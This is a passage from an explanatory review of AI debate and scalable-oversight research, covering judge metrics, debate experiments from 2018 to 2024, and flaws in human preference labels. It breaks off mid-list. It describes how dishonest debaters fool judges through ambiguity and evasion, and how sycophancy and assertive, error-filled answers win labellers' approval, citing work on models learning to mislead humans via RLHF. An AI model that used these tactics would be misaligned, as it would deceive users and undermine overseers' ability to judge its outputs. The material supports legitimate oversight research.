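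Judges can have a strong tendency to trust a consultant. Before any training, Arnesen and colleagues' AI judge agreed with a single consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate, which suggests that much of debate's advantage in their experiment came from the judge hearing both sides.

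### Accuracy and confidence

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer. It needs to be compared with random guessing, which scores 50% on average with two options and 25% with four. A hesitant mistake lowers accuracy as much as a confident one.

The Brier score takes confidence into account. If p is the probability that the judge gave to the answer that turns out to be correct, the penalty for a two-option question is:

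(1 − p)²

Researchers average the penalties over all questions, so a lower score is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose two judges are each right on 70 of 100 questions. One always claims to be 70% sure and scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The other always claims to be 95% sure and scores about 0.27, which is worse than always saying 50%. The score also gives judges a reason to be honest, because someone who is 70% sure can expect the lowest penalty by saying 70%.

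The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge who always says 50% can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell them apart. To measure calibration separately, Bowman and colleagues sorted answers into five levels of confidence and compared each level with the share of its answers that were correct. For example, if 39% of the answers in the 42% confidence group were correct, the error for that group was 3 percentage points. The calibration error is the average of these errors across the groups.

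In their exam experiment, the assistant's help raised accuracy by 18 points, but it also raised average confidence by 26 points and doubled the calibration error from 6 to 12. When the participants' combined vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Such errors could affect training directly, because some developers use the judge's confidence as the reward, as Arnesen and colleagues did with their AI judge.

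Michael and colleagues instead used a logarithmic score, log₂(p), where p is the probability the judge gives the correct answer, and deducted 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops gets −1, while one who gives the correct answer a 1% chance gets −6.6 or lower. Because of the deduction, the score reflects how well people judge with limited time.

### Telling true claims from false ones

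Two judges can have the same accuracy and different weaknesses. Suppose a judge hears equal numbers of true and false claims, and accepts 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. The judge is right about 80% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, for an accuracy of 70%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, divides this performance into two parts:

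d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.40) = 0.84 + 0.25 ≈ 1.1

c = −½ [z(0.80) + z(0.40)] = −½ (0.84 − 0.25) ≈ −0.29

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. The first number, d′, measures how well the judge separates true claims from false ones, and it is zero for a judge who accepts both equally often. The second, c, measures bias, and a negative value means the judge leans towards accepting claims. Both calculations assume that the apparent strengths of true claims and of false claims follow bell curves of equal width.

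A more trusting judge might accept 95% of true claims and 55% of false ones. Accuracy is again 70%, but d′ is about 1.5 and c about −0.9. Removing the bias while keeping d′ the same would raise this judge's accuracy to about 78%, but would raise the original judge's by less than one percentage point. Training in scepticism could therefore help the trusting judge a lot, whereas the original judge needs better evidence or reasoning.

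In the consultancy sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, judges leaned towards believing human consultants and slightly towards disbelieving GPT-4. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges accepted only 13% of its wrong answers but also rejected 26% of its correct ones (c ≈ 0.24).

### Agreement between raters

Researchers can measure how often raters agree without any answer key, but some agreement happens by chance. If two raters each choose the first option 80% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the question, they will both choose it on 64% of items and both choose the second on 4%. They agree on 68% of items without having looked at the content. Cohen's kappa measures how far actual agreement exceeds this level, as a share of the most it could. If the two raters agree on 74% of items:

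κ = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 74% is much less impressive than it looks.

Raters also agree when they make the same mistake, so two people who always prefer the longer answer will have a kappa of 1, however often that answer is wrong. Low agreement is more informative, because when two raters disagree on a question with two options and one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 26% of items, their error rates must add up to at least 26%, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 87%.

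*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports the two measures separately. Its experiments gave the same claims to human judges and to AI judges, some with human-like personas. The AI judges with personas were more accurate than the people, who were right 70.1% of the time, so these AI judges must have disagreed with people on some claims.

### How many judgments are enough

Small studies can easily mistake luck for an effect. Suppose researchers want to tell an accuracy of 60% from one of 70%. By the usual convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of judgments that they need in each condition is approximately:

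n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Comparing two methods takes about 700 judgments in total. Distinguishing 60% from 65% takes nearly 1,500 per condition, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. A smaller study that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

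The formula assumes that every judgment is independent. Repeated judgments by one person carry less information than the same number from different people, because a good judge tends to be right repeatedly. If each judge answers 20 questions and the correlation between one judge's results is just 0.05, the required number of judgments rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, from about 350 to about 690 per condition. Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies from only 19 participants, who often judged several times. They acknowledge that the judgments were not strictly independent and ran additional checks. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem in their human experiments by having each person evaluate only one debate.

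### Questions of value

Accuracy, the Brier score and d′ all require an answer key. Researchers don't have one for a question such as whether a city should close a street to cars. They can separate out the factual parts, such as the effect on traffic, and score those with these measures. For the rest, they can look for signs that the person would answer differently if they were informed and able to reflect.

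Stability over time is one sign of answer quality. Researchers ask the same question again some weeks later, when people have probably forgotten their first answer. If nothing relevant has changed and someone answers differently, at least one of the answers doesn't reflect a settled view. But people may have changed their minds for good reasons, and they can also hold the same prejudice all their lives.

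Another test is to change something that should not matter, such as the order of the options or an irrelevant word, to see whether the answer changes. In Irving and Askell's best example, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements and randomly assigned them White-sounding or African American-sounding names. Otherwise identical résumés had significantly different chances of a response depending on the name. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called back, but most people would agree that the name should not affect the decision. The study therefore has a partial source of truth, which can reveal mistakes but not the right answers.

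Researchers could use the same design on raters. Suppose raters recommend a callback for 30% of résumés with one set of names and 24% of the same résumés with the other set. The name must have changed the recommendation for at least 6% of the résumés. The true figure could be higher, because raters who favour one group can cancel out raters who favour the other. The gap also doesn't show whether raters recommended too many people from one group or too few from the other, and a rater who rejects everyone would show no gap.

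Irving and Askell suggest adding a few rounds of debate to this task. Arguing against a candidate because of their name might strike judges as obviously racist, and some might stop discriminating. Irving and Askell also note that the employers in the original study, unlike these judges, did not know they were in an experiment. Judges who know that researchers are watching may hide a bias they would act on elsewhere.

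UK AISI lists a related test as an open problem for scalable oversight. Researchers would make small changes to the input of a procedure such as debate and see whether the outcome changes drastically.

A more direct test is to tell people the relevant facts, including what influenced their answer, and ask whether they stand by it. For example, researchers could show raters their own callback rates for each set of names. If a rater then withdraws a recommendation, that is good evidence that it was a mistake by the rater's own standards. Keeping it is harder to interpret, because the rater may have a reason or may be defending a bias. The choice of facts can also steer people, so researchers should have each side of the dispute choose the facts for a different group. If endorsement depends on who chose the facts, it is weak evidence of what a fully informed person would say.

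### Separating disagreement from error

UK AISI's agenda on human error assumes that every AI output has a quality that someone could in theory know. Under that assumption, when two raters contradict each other, at least one is mistaken. But some disagreements about values may remain even at reflective equilibrium, so researchers need a way to tell such disagreements apart from mistakes.

The first check is whether the raters answered the same question. Michael and colleagues point out that the right reading of an ambiguous question can depend on the asker's situation and goals. Two raters who imagine different situations can contradict each other without either making a mistake.

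Asking raters the same question twice helps distinguish real disagreement from a weak preference they all share. For example, a single round of labels might show 60 of 100 raters preferring output A and 40 preferring B, which could happen in either case. If every rater leans weakly towards A and picks it with a probability of 60%, each will give the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If 60 raters firmly favour A and 40 firmly favour B, nearly all of them will repeat their answer.

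Researchers can then give both sides the same facts. If 30 of the 40 people who chose B switch to A, most of the disagreement came from missing or false information. The other ten may hold different values, particularly if they also give the same answer when the question is reworded. They may also share a bias that the facts did not correct, and so may the 90 people who now agree on A.

Failing one of these tests is therefore more informative than passing all of them. Many defenders of slavery were wrong but would have passed, because they held their view for decades, gave the same answer however the question was worded, and knew a lot about how enslaved people lived.

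## Experiments with debate judges, 2018 to 2024

Because AI systems could not yet argue in ordinary language, researchers running early debate experiments either replaced language with something simpler or had people play the AI systems. In 2023, researchers began using language models as debaters, and by 2024 some used them as judges too.

### A debate about pixels

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2018 with images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw an image hidden from the judge, a neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels. One program named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen four or six. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the program with the wrong digit could choose misleading ones. The program whose digit the judge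 scored higher won.

The judge identified 59.4% of the digits when shown six random pixels. When the programs chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the judge identified 48.2% of the digits from random pixels, and the honest program won 85.2% of the time when the programs chose them. The test was demanding because the honest program had to beat all nine wrong digits in separate games to win on an image.

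The programs chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game and checking how the judge's network would respond, not by learning to debate. They therefore played close to optimally against this particular judge, which is hard to arrange with people.

The honest program's advantage depended heavily on making the liar name a digit in advance. In a second version, the liar named no digit in advance and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. The honest program's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The liar could now switch to whichever wrong digit fit the visible pixels, instead of having to defend one answer, such as "8", whatever the honest program revealed.

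Debate also changed the kind of mistake the judge made. With random pixels, the mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits. In debate, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this probably happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, not the background. The best proof that a 5 is not an 8 is the gap where the 8 would have a line, and the honest program could not show that gap. Debate removed most of the judge's errors, but a capable liar could repeatedly exploit those that remained.

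### People play the debaters

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who could not see it had to decide which animal it showed. The debaters talked to the judge and drew rectangles on the photograph, and the judge saw the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater could reveal one pixel per game.

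Suppose Alice truthfully says a small rectangle in an image contains a cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the image shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another explanation. Each new lie has to fit everything the two have already said. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. The option to reveal a pixel is useful even if neither debater uses it, because if Alice lies about a colour and Bob does not reveal the pixel that would expose her, he has effectively conceded the point.

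The honest player usually won these informal games, but Irving and Askell found that a judge could spoil them by asking each player to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player can describe what is there, but many people can't invent a consistent false picture that quickly. The judge then picks the right player because of a human weakness that an AI debater might not share. Irving and Askell were wary of running a full experiment without more careful design.

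Experts at OpenAI also debated questions in theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. One question was whether the classes P and BPP are probably equal. P contains the problems a computer can solve reasonably fast by following fixed steps. BPP contains those it can solve reasonably fast if it may also flip coins and accept a small chance of error. The debaters could point to a short excerpt from a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to a page that answered the question.

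The debaters wrote a complete transcript with little input from a judge, so that their nervousness and hesitation would not show, and several laypeople read it afterwards. Even the layperson who had been present during the debate believed the liar, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding but did not know about it. An honest debater therefore needs to know what the judge is thinking as well as the right answer.

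In the next debate, a judge could interrupt with questions. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false inputs makes a logical formula true. The liar claimed the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of inputs, and described an algorithm that supposedly achieved this. The honest debater said the number of steps probably grows exponentially.

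The honest debater asked the liar to specify exactly what one step of the algorithm did, then quoted Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities of all outcomes must always add up to one. The probabilities after the liar's step didn't add up to one. The liar replied that a later measurement would correct the total, and the honest debater answered that the laws of physics have to hold before the measurement too. The debate then reached its limit. Every judge picked the honest debater, including those who had only read the transcript.

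The two debates differed in topic and rules, so the judge's questions may not explain the improvement. Irving and Askell present the transcript as an illustration rather than as data. The P and BPP debate is more informative because one clear failure is enough to show that an honest expert can lose to a liar over a simple misunderstanding.

### Physics questions and the problem of ambiguity

A team at OpenAI took up this work in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team started with a conventional experiment. Two debaters exchanged messages of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many paid online workers and compare their answers with those of workers who had seen no argument, or only one explanation.

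The team gave up this plan partly because online workers tend to rush. But debates remained unreliable even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. The team stopped looking for small statistical improvements and set a harder target. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes, and everyone taking part should feel that dishonesty is a fundamental disadvantage.

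The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of concepts. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.) The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but preferred physics because the judge has to reason with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, a problem it thought debate would need to overcome.

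In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often evade the honest debater's pointed questions by pretending not to understand them, asking a question in return, or repeating the most persuasive part of the original argument. Some dishonest debaters divided the problem up in a misleading way and then made only true statements within that framework. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

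The researchers responded with stricter rules. Each debater supported an answer with a few short claims, and the other raised objections to them. The debate then moved to one disputed objection, and the debaters repeated the process for it. In the end the judge ruled on a single narrow claim, and the debater who won that claim won the whole debate.

These rules made another weakness more obvious. Short claims leave out context, so they are often ambiguous, and a dishonest debater can choose the meaning later. In one debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued:

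1. When the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases.
2. Therefore the water spills over.

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't necessarily spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. Neither meaning makes both steps true. The dishonest debater used one meaning to defend the first step and the other to defend the second. Explaining this to a judge took more space than the rules allowed, and the judge couldn't simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters also made ambiguous statements.

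Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination as a remedy. A debater could question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which step the debater would attack. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask such a copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air, then attack the second step if the copy says no and the first if it says yes. If the copies contradict each other, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it uses little of the judge's time.

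An AI system can be copied easily but a person can't, so the researchers devised two substitutes. In the first, whenever an answer seemed to depend on what had happened since an earlier point in the debate, the debaters went back to that point, settled the meaning and replayed the debate from there. This relied on both debaters acting in good faith. The second used teams of two, with one partner kept out of the room to answer as the "copy". The researchers had not yet tested the second method when they published their report.

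Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but they gave no win rates. None of the experiments described below, which ran from 2022 to 2024, replicated the benefit. Most let debaters reply to each other and some let judges ask questions, but none let anyone question an earlier copy of a debater. The case for cross-examination therefore rests on the reasoning behind it and its inventors' informal experience. The inventors had also already found a different problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so large that neither side can find the flaw.

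### Two studies that found no benefit

Researchers at New York University returned to texts hidden from the judges, which let them collect far more judgments. They used QuALITY, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. During that time they could search the story, or click on a quotation to go to the relevant passage. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations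 and the arguments.

For about half the questions, both hurried and careful readers in an earlier test had found the wrong answer tempting. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% when the arguments were added. Accuracy was also lower with arguments than with quotations alone in the two remaining groups of questions, by 2.8 and 4.6 percentage points.

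A lack of data does not explain this result. The published dataset covers about 1,500 questions, each judged by three people, so a large benefit from the arguments would probably have been visible.

In a survey of 91 of the judges, those who reported reading the quotations had been more accurate than those who did not. Reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter had ignored the arguments because they did not trust them. Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, although the arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

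Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was to blame, because the writers had produced their arguments independently and nobody pointed out the flaws in a misleading one. They tested this explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a follow-up in which ten professional writers wrote replies to the existing arguments. The team also chose its judges more carefully, keeping the better-performing half of the 32 people in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges could decline to answer. The incentives initially favored declining if they were less than 60% sure, and the researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

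| Judges' responses after the second round | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only, 60% rule | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations and arguments, 60% rule | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations only, 75% rule | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations and arguments, 75% rule | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Judges again did no better with the arguments and replies than without them, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. With at most 16 judges, the two-turn study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. Poor writing was probably not the main reason for the earlier result, since two researchers gave a sample of the two-turn study's arguments an average rating of more than 7 out of 10.

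### Skilled debaters and judges who cannot read the story

A year later, Michael and colleagues, another team at New York University, used questions from the same collection and reported the first clear success for debate with people as judges. They recruited 12 members of the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, along with six of the researchers and a master's student who had studied legal argument. The participants took turns as debaters and judges. The judge never saw the story but could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

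Judges picked the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancy sessions, in which they had a single adviser. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 in consultancy.

The average consultancy quoted 5.8% of the story and the average debate only 3.5%, so reading more of the story does not explain why judges did better in debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent could have refuted it but did not. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge needs to see evidence for almost every claim.

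They also examined the mistakes, about 25 in each condition. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debates, the most common problems were that the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence (46%) and that the judge had missed a clear argument the honest debater had made (38%). In a quarter of the mistaken debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. A rule requiring a second round would prevent that mistake.

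Michael and colleagues find the overlooked evidence encouraging, because more skilled debaters should miss less of it. But dishonest debaters would also become more skilled, and the transcripts don't show how many winning lies the students failed to think of. Judges were also overconfident in their surest debate verdicts. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

The team also ran the experiment with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, in place of the human debaters. This time debate had no advantage, as judges were right in 78% of the AI debates and 80% of the AI consultancies. GPT-4 often failed to address its opponent's points, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at deceiving judges, so a judge facing a single consultant had less need of an opponent to point out false claims.

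Michael and colleagues infer from these four results that debate improves as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy gets worse. Judges were right more often with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters (84% against 78%), and less often with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants (74% against 80%). The pattern fits the theory, but neither AI result differed significantly from either human result. GPT-4 also differs from people in many ways besides skill. For example, OpenAI tried to train it to be honest.

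### Language models take over as debaters

In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this idea more directly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They again used questions about stories that the judge could not read, but language models did all the debating. To make the debaters more persuasive, they generated several arguments at each turn and used a model to select the one most likely to convince a judge. The selection did not use the correct answers, so it rewarded persuasive arguments for either side.

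Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Weaker language models acting as judges reached 76% with debate and 48% without it. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The theory behind debate predicts this if persuasion helps the honest side more than the dishonest one.

Khan and colleagues thus showed that the lack of any benefit with GPT-4 in 2023 reflected how that model debated in that set-up, not a general limit on AI debaters. Michael and colleagues had anticipated this, noting that they had not worked hard on GPT-4's instructions and that it might not yet argue or deceive as well as people do.

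Using models as debaters also solved several practical problems in the earlier experiments. A model does not hesitate or blush when it lies. It can take part in thousands of debates, and researchers can select or train it to win, which brings the debates closer to the skilled play that Irving and Askell wanted to test. Researchers can also copy it, as cross-examination requires. But a model trained to be honest may be unusually bad at lying, so researchers need to check how often it can make a judge believe a wrong answer.

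### Why the results changed

The New York studies of 2022 and 2023 both used difficult questions from the same collection, but they differed in what the judge could see and in what the researchers compared debate with. These differences may explain why the studies appear to contradict each other.

| Study | Judge's access to the story | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Could search it for 90 seconds | Quotations without arguments | No gain |
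| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Could search it for up to 5 minutes | Quotations without arguments | No gain |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Only what the debaters quoted | One consultant | 84% against 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Only what the debaters quoted | Question and answers alone | 88% against 60% |

The 2022 judges could also look for the answer in the story itself. They answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly without any help, and nearly three-quarters with the quotations, which showed them where to look. Arguments could then add little, and they took time to read. The judges in the 2023 study had almost nothing to go on besides the debates. Before 91% of the debates, they gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

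The choice of comparison matters even more. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help someone who already has the relevant quotations. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposing advisers are better than one unreliable adviser. Khan and colleagues measured their largest gain against judges who knew nothing about the story, so it includes the benefit of reading the quotations. Debate could still beat consultancy even if both 2022 results are correct. To find out whether the arguments in the 2023 debates helped judges beyond the quotations, researchers would have to show new judges only the quotations and see how well they did.

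Differences between the judges are another likely reason. The 2022 judges were paid online workers or freelancers who could not question the writers. The 2023 judges were mostly experienced debaters who learned the task over several months, received feedback after every session and could ask about anything they did not understand. The difference in whether judges could ask questions recalls the failed debate about P and BPP.

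In their first paper, Parrish and colleagues favoured the explanation that debates need more than one turn, but later experiments have given it less support. Their second study found no benefit from adding a turn. Arnesen and colleagues later trained language models to debate, with another model as the judge, and found the judge equally accurate after one turn and after two. Replies may still matter when a human judge can steer the debate towards a point of confusion, but extra turns do not seem to help on their own.

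It also looks less certain that consultancy gets worse as advisers become more skilled. When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants who had only one turn, judges' verdicts were slightly more accurate with the stronger consultants, though this difference could have been due to chance.

### Tasks without a hidden text

The 2023 study and Khan and colleagues' experiment both used questions about a text that the judge could not read. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested whether debate also helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. Besides questions about hidden texts, it used problems in mathematics, programming, logic and reasoning about images. In these problems, the judge saw the same information as the debaters but was a weaker language model, so the debaters' advantage was their greater ability.

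Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer at random. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone on questions about hidden texts, but the results of that comparison were mixed on the other tasks. Stronger debaters led to more accurate judges, though the effect was smaller than earlier studies had suggested.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI systems choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people would use them. This choice matters because one debater always argues for a false answer when answers are assigned, whereas in the original proposal the debaters can both defend the true one. When the systems chose their answers, the judge accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

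The study narrowed the conclusion that people could draw from the hidden-text experiments. But all its judges were language models, so it did not show that debate fails for human judges on reasoning tasks. A weak model may fail to follow a mathematical argument that a person could follow, or accept a bad one that a person would question.

### Is a hidden text a good substitute for superior reasoning?

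In 2018 few AI systems could outperform people, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, and described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Critics can object that these are different problems. A judge who has not read a story usually understands the right passage once someone finds it, but a judge who can see every line of a difficult proof may still not know whether it is correct.

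Hiding a text from the judge also makes debate look better in two ways. First, the unaided judge can do little more than guess, so almost any honest information produces a large gain. Second, the honest debater can offer quotations that the software has verified, a kind of proof that isn't available in most disputes about reasoning. In the iceberg debates, for example, both sides agreed about what was in the water but disagreed about what "displacement" meant, which no quotation could have settled.

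The evidence from tasks without hidden texts supports the objection. Barnes and colleagues tried both kinds of question and found that intelligent judges still got physics questions wrong after an hour, at least under the early rules. Kenton and colleagues found consistent gains over an unaided judge only where they hid a text. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how their result would carry over to differences in reasoning or persuasive skill.

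But knowing and reasoning overlap. The 2023 study left out questions that readers could answer from one or two sentences, so judges usually had to combine several pieces of evidence and weigh rival interpretations. Arnesen and colleagues divided their hidden-text questions into easy and hard ones. Debate beat a single consultant by nine percentage points on both (82.5% against 73.5% on easy questions, and 65.7% against 56.7% on hard ones). Its lead over two consultants who could not see each other's arguments was only 0.3 points on the easy questions but 3.7 on the hard ones. If that difference is real, debaters' direct replies to each other are more useful on hard questions.

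Some of the work people want from AI systems also resembles the hidden-text task. Someone who asks whether a thousand-page contract contains a particular obligation, or whether a large program sends data to an outside server, may understand the relevant lines once an AI system points to them. An experiment with a hidden story is a reasonable model of this work, although a real document would be much longer and the stakes higher.

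Debate about a story is a worse model of cases where the judge cannot understand the decisive step even after seeing it. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate between AI systems with a human moderator, Bowman hoped that every answer people rely on would come down to something that a human fully understood. Judges in the 2023 study often accepted claims without that understanding, because the other debater had not refuted them. An opponent can usually find the passage in a story that exposes a lie, but may know that something is wrong in a long technical argument and be unable to say where. The judge would then trust the claim because it had not been refuted.

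## What everyday preference labels contain, 2022 to 2026

Developers have mostly trained assistants on people's answers to direct questions, not on debates. When a labeller compares two responses, no opponent points out mistakes in either, so the label depends on what the labeller notices in the time available.

### How often labellers agree

HH-RLHF, a collection of preference labels that Anthropic published in 2022, contains about 160,000 training pairs. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's labellers on about 63% of pairs. Wu also had 50 online workers judge pairs from the collection, and their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time. Guessing would match half the labels, so the two figures correspond to a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of about 0.26 and 0.12.

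Wu takes the 63% to mean that 10 to 15% of the labels are noise. A simple calculation suggests more. If researchers and labellers each make independent mistakes at a rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.63, which gives e ≈ 0.24

Some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste, in which case neither side is mistaken. Wu also cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that preferences diverged on more than 30% of examples for systematic reasons rather than because of noise.

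Agreement also depends on what labellers have to judge. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports how often online workers agreed when checking responses for ten kinds of error. On a scale that corrects for chance, their agreement was 0.94 on whether a response refused a reasonable request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. A factual error is harder to spot than a refusal because finding it may take a search.

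Even good agreement can come from shared mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), students judged whether computer programs were correct. Two students' judgments had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If the students had made their mistakes independently, the correlation between their judgments would have been only about 0.49², or 0.24, so they must have been overlooking many of the same bugs.

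### Confident responses and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues looked for mistakes of this kind in ordinary labels. In their first experiment, one group of workers marked errors in 900 outputs, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Another group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they chose. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

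The workers also had trouble judging one quality at a time. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that belonged to a different request. Workers correctly rated it lower more than 97% of the time, but they also marked it as containing more factual errors, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a response's statements false. Their poor overall impression of the response seems to have affected how they judged its accuracy.

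In a second experiment, the researchers told the language models to answer cautiously or assertively, but didn't show the workers these instructions. The researchers also checked a sample of the outputs to estimate how many contained errors.

| Style of response | Workers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
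| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive responses contained the most errors, and workers reported the fewest in them. Workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, but at about one-eleventh of the researchers' rate in assertive ones. The researchers' rates are rough, because they checked 300 outputs, about 60 for each of five styles, and knew the hypothesis being tested. But even after a large correction to those rates, workers would still have missed most errors in the assertive responses.

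Workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of responses they checked, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. That is very little time to read two responses, look up their claims and check for several other kinds of error.

Assertive responses also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, since better responses may sound more assured. Hosking and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence that training adds to the problem. Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses people rated equally good. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

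Style misleads people in other studies too. Hosking and colleagues cite Kabir and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers written by people. Errors appeared in 52% of ChatGPT's answers, but readers still preferred its answers 39% of the time, apparently because they were wordy and chatty.

### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy. According to Hosking and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that optimising models for human preferences can make them more sycophantic and less truthful.

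Labels can reward sycophancy without anyone intending it. Suppose a user asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One response explains why it supposedly is, and the other explains that it isn't. A labeller who shares the user's belief will probably prefer the first. If users supply the labels, the person who holds the false belief also judges the correction.

Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia argue in a 2026 theoretical paper, which Wu cites, that RLHF can amplify sycophancy when labellers are biased in this way.

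Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model could mislead people, but in that test they explicitly told the model to deceive. Their human study therefore did not show whether ordinary training alone would make a model more misleading.

### Training a model on flawed approval

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model answered questions about long passages from QuALITY, the collection used in the New York debate experiments. It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed a full set of tests, about 34 per problem.

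The researchers trained models with three different rewards:

- For the questions, one reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments in Khan and colleagues' debate study.
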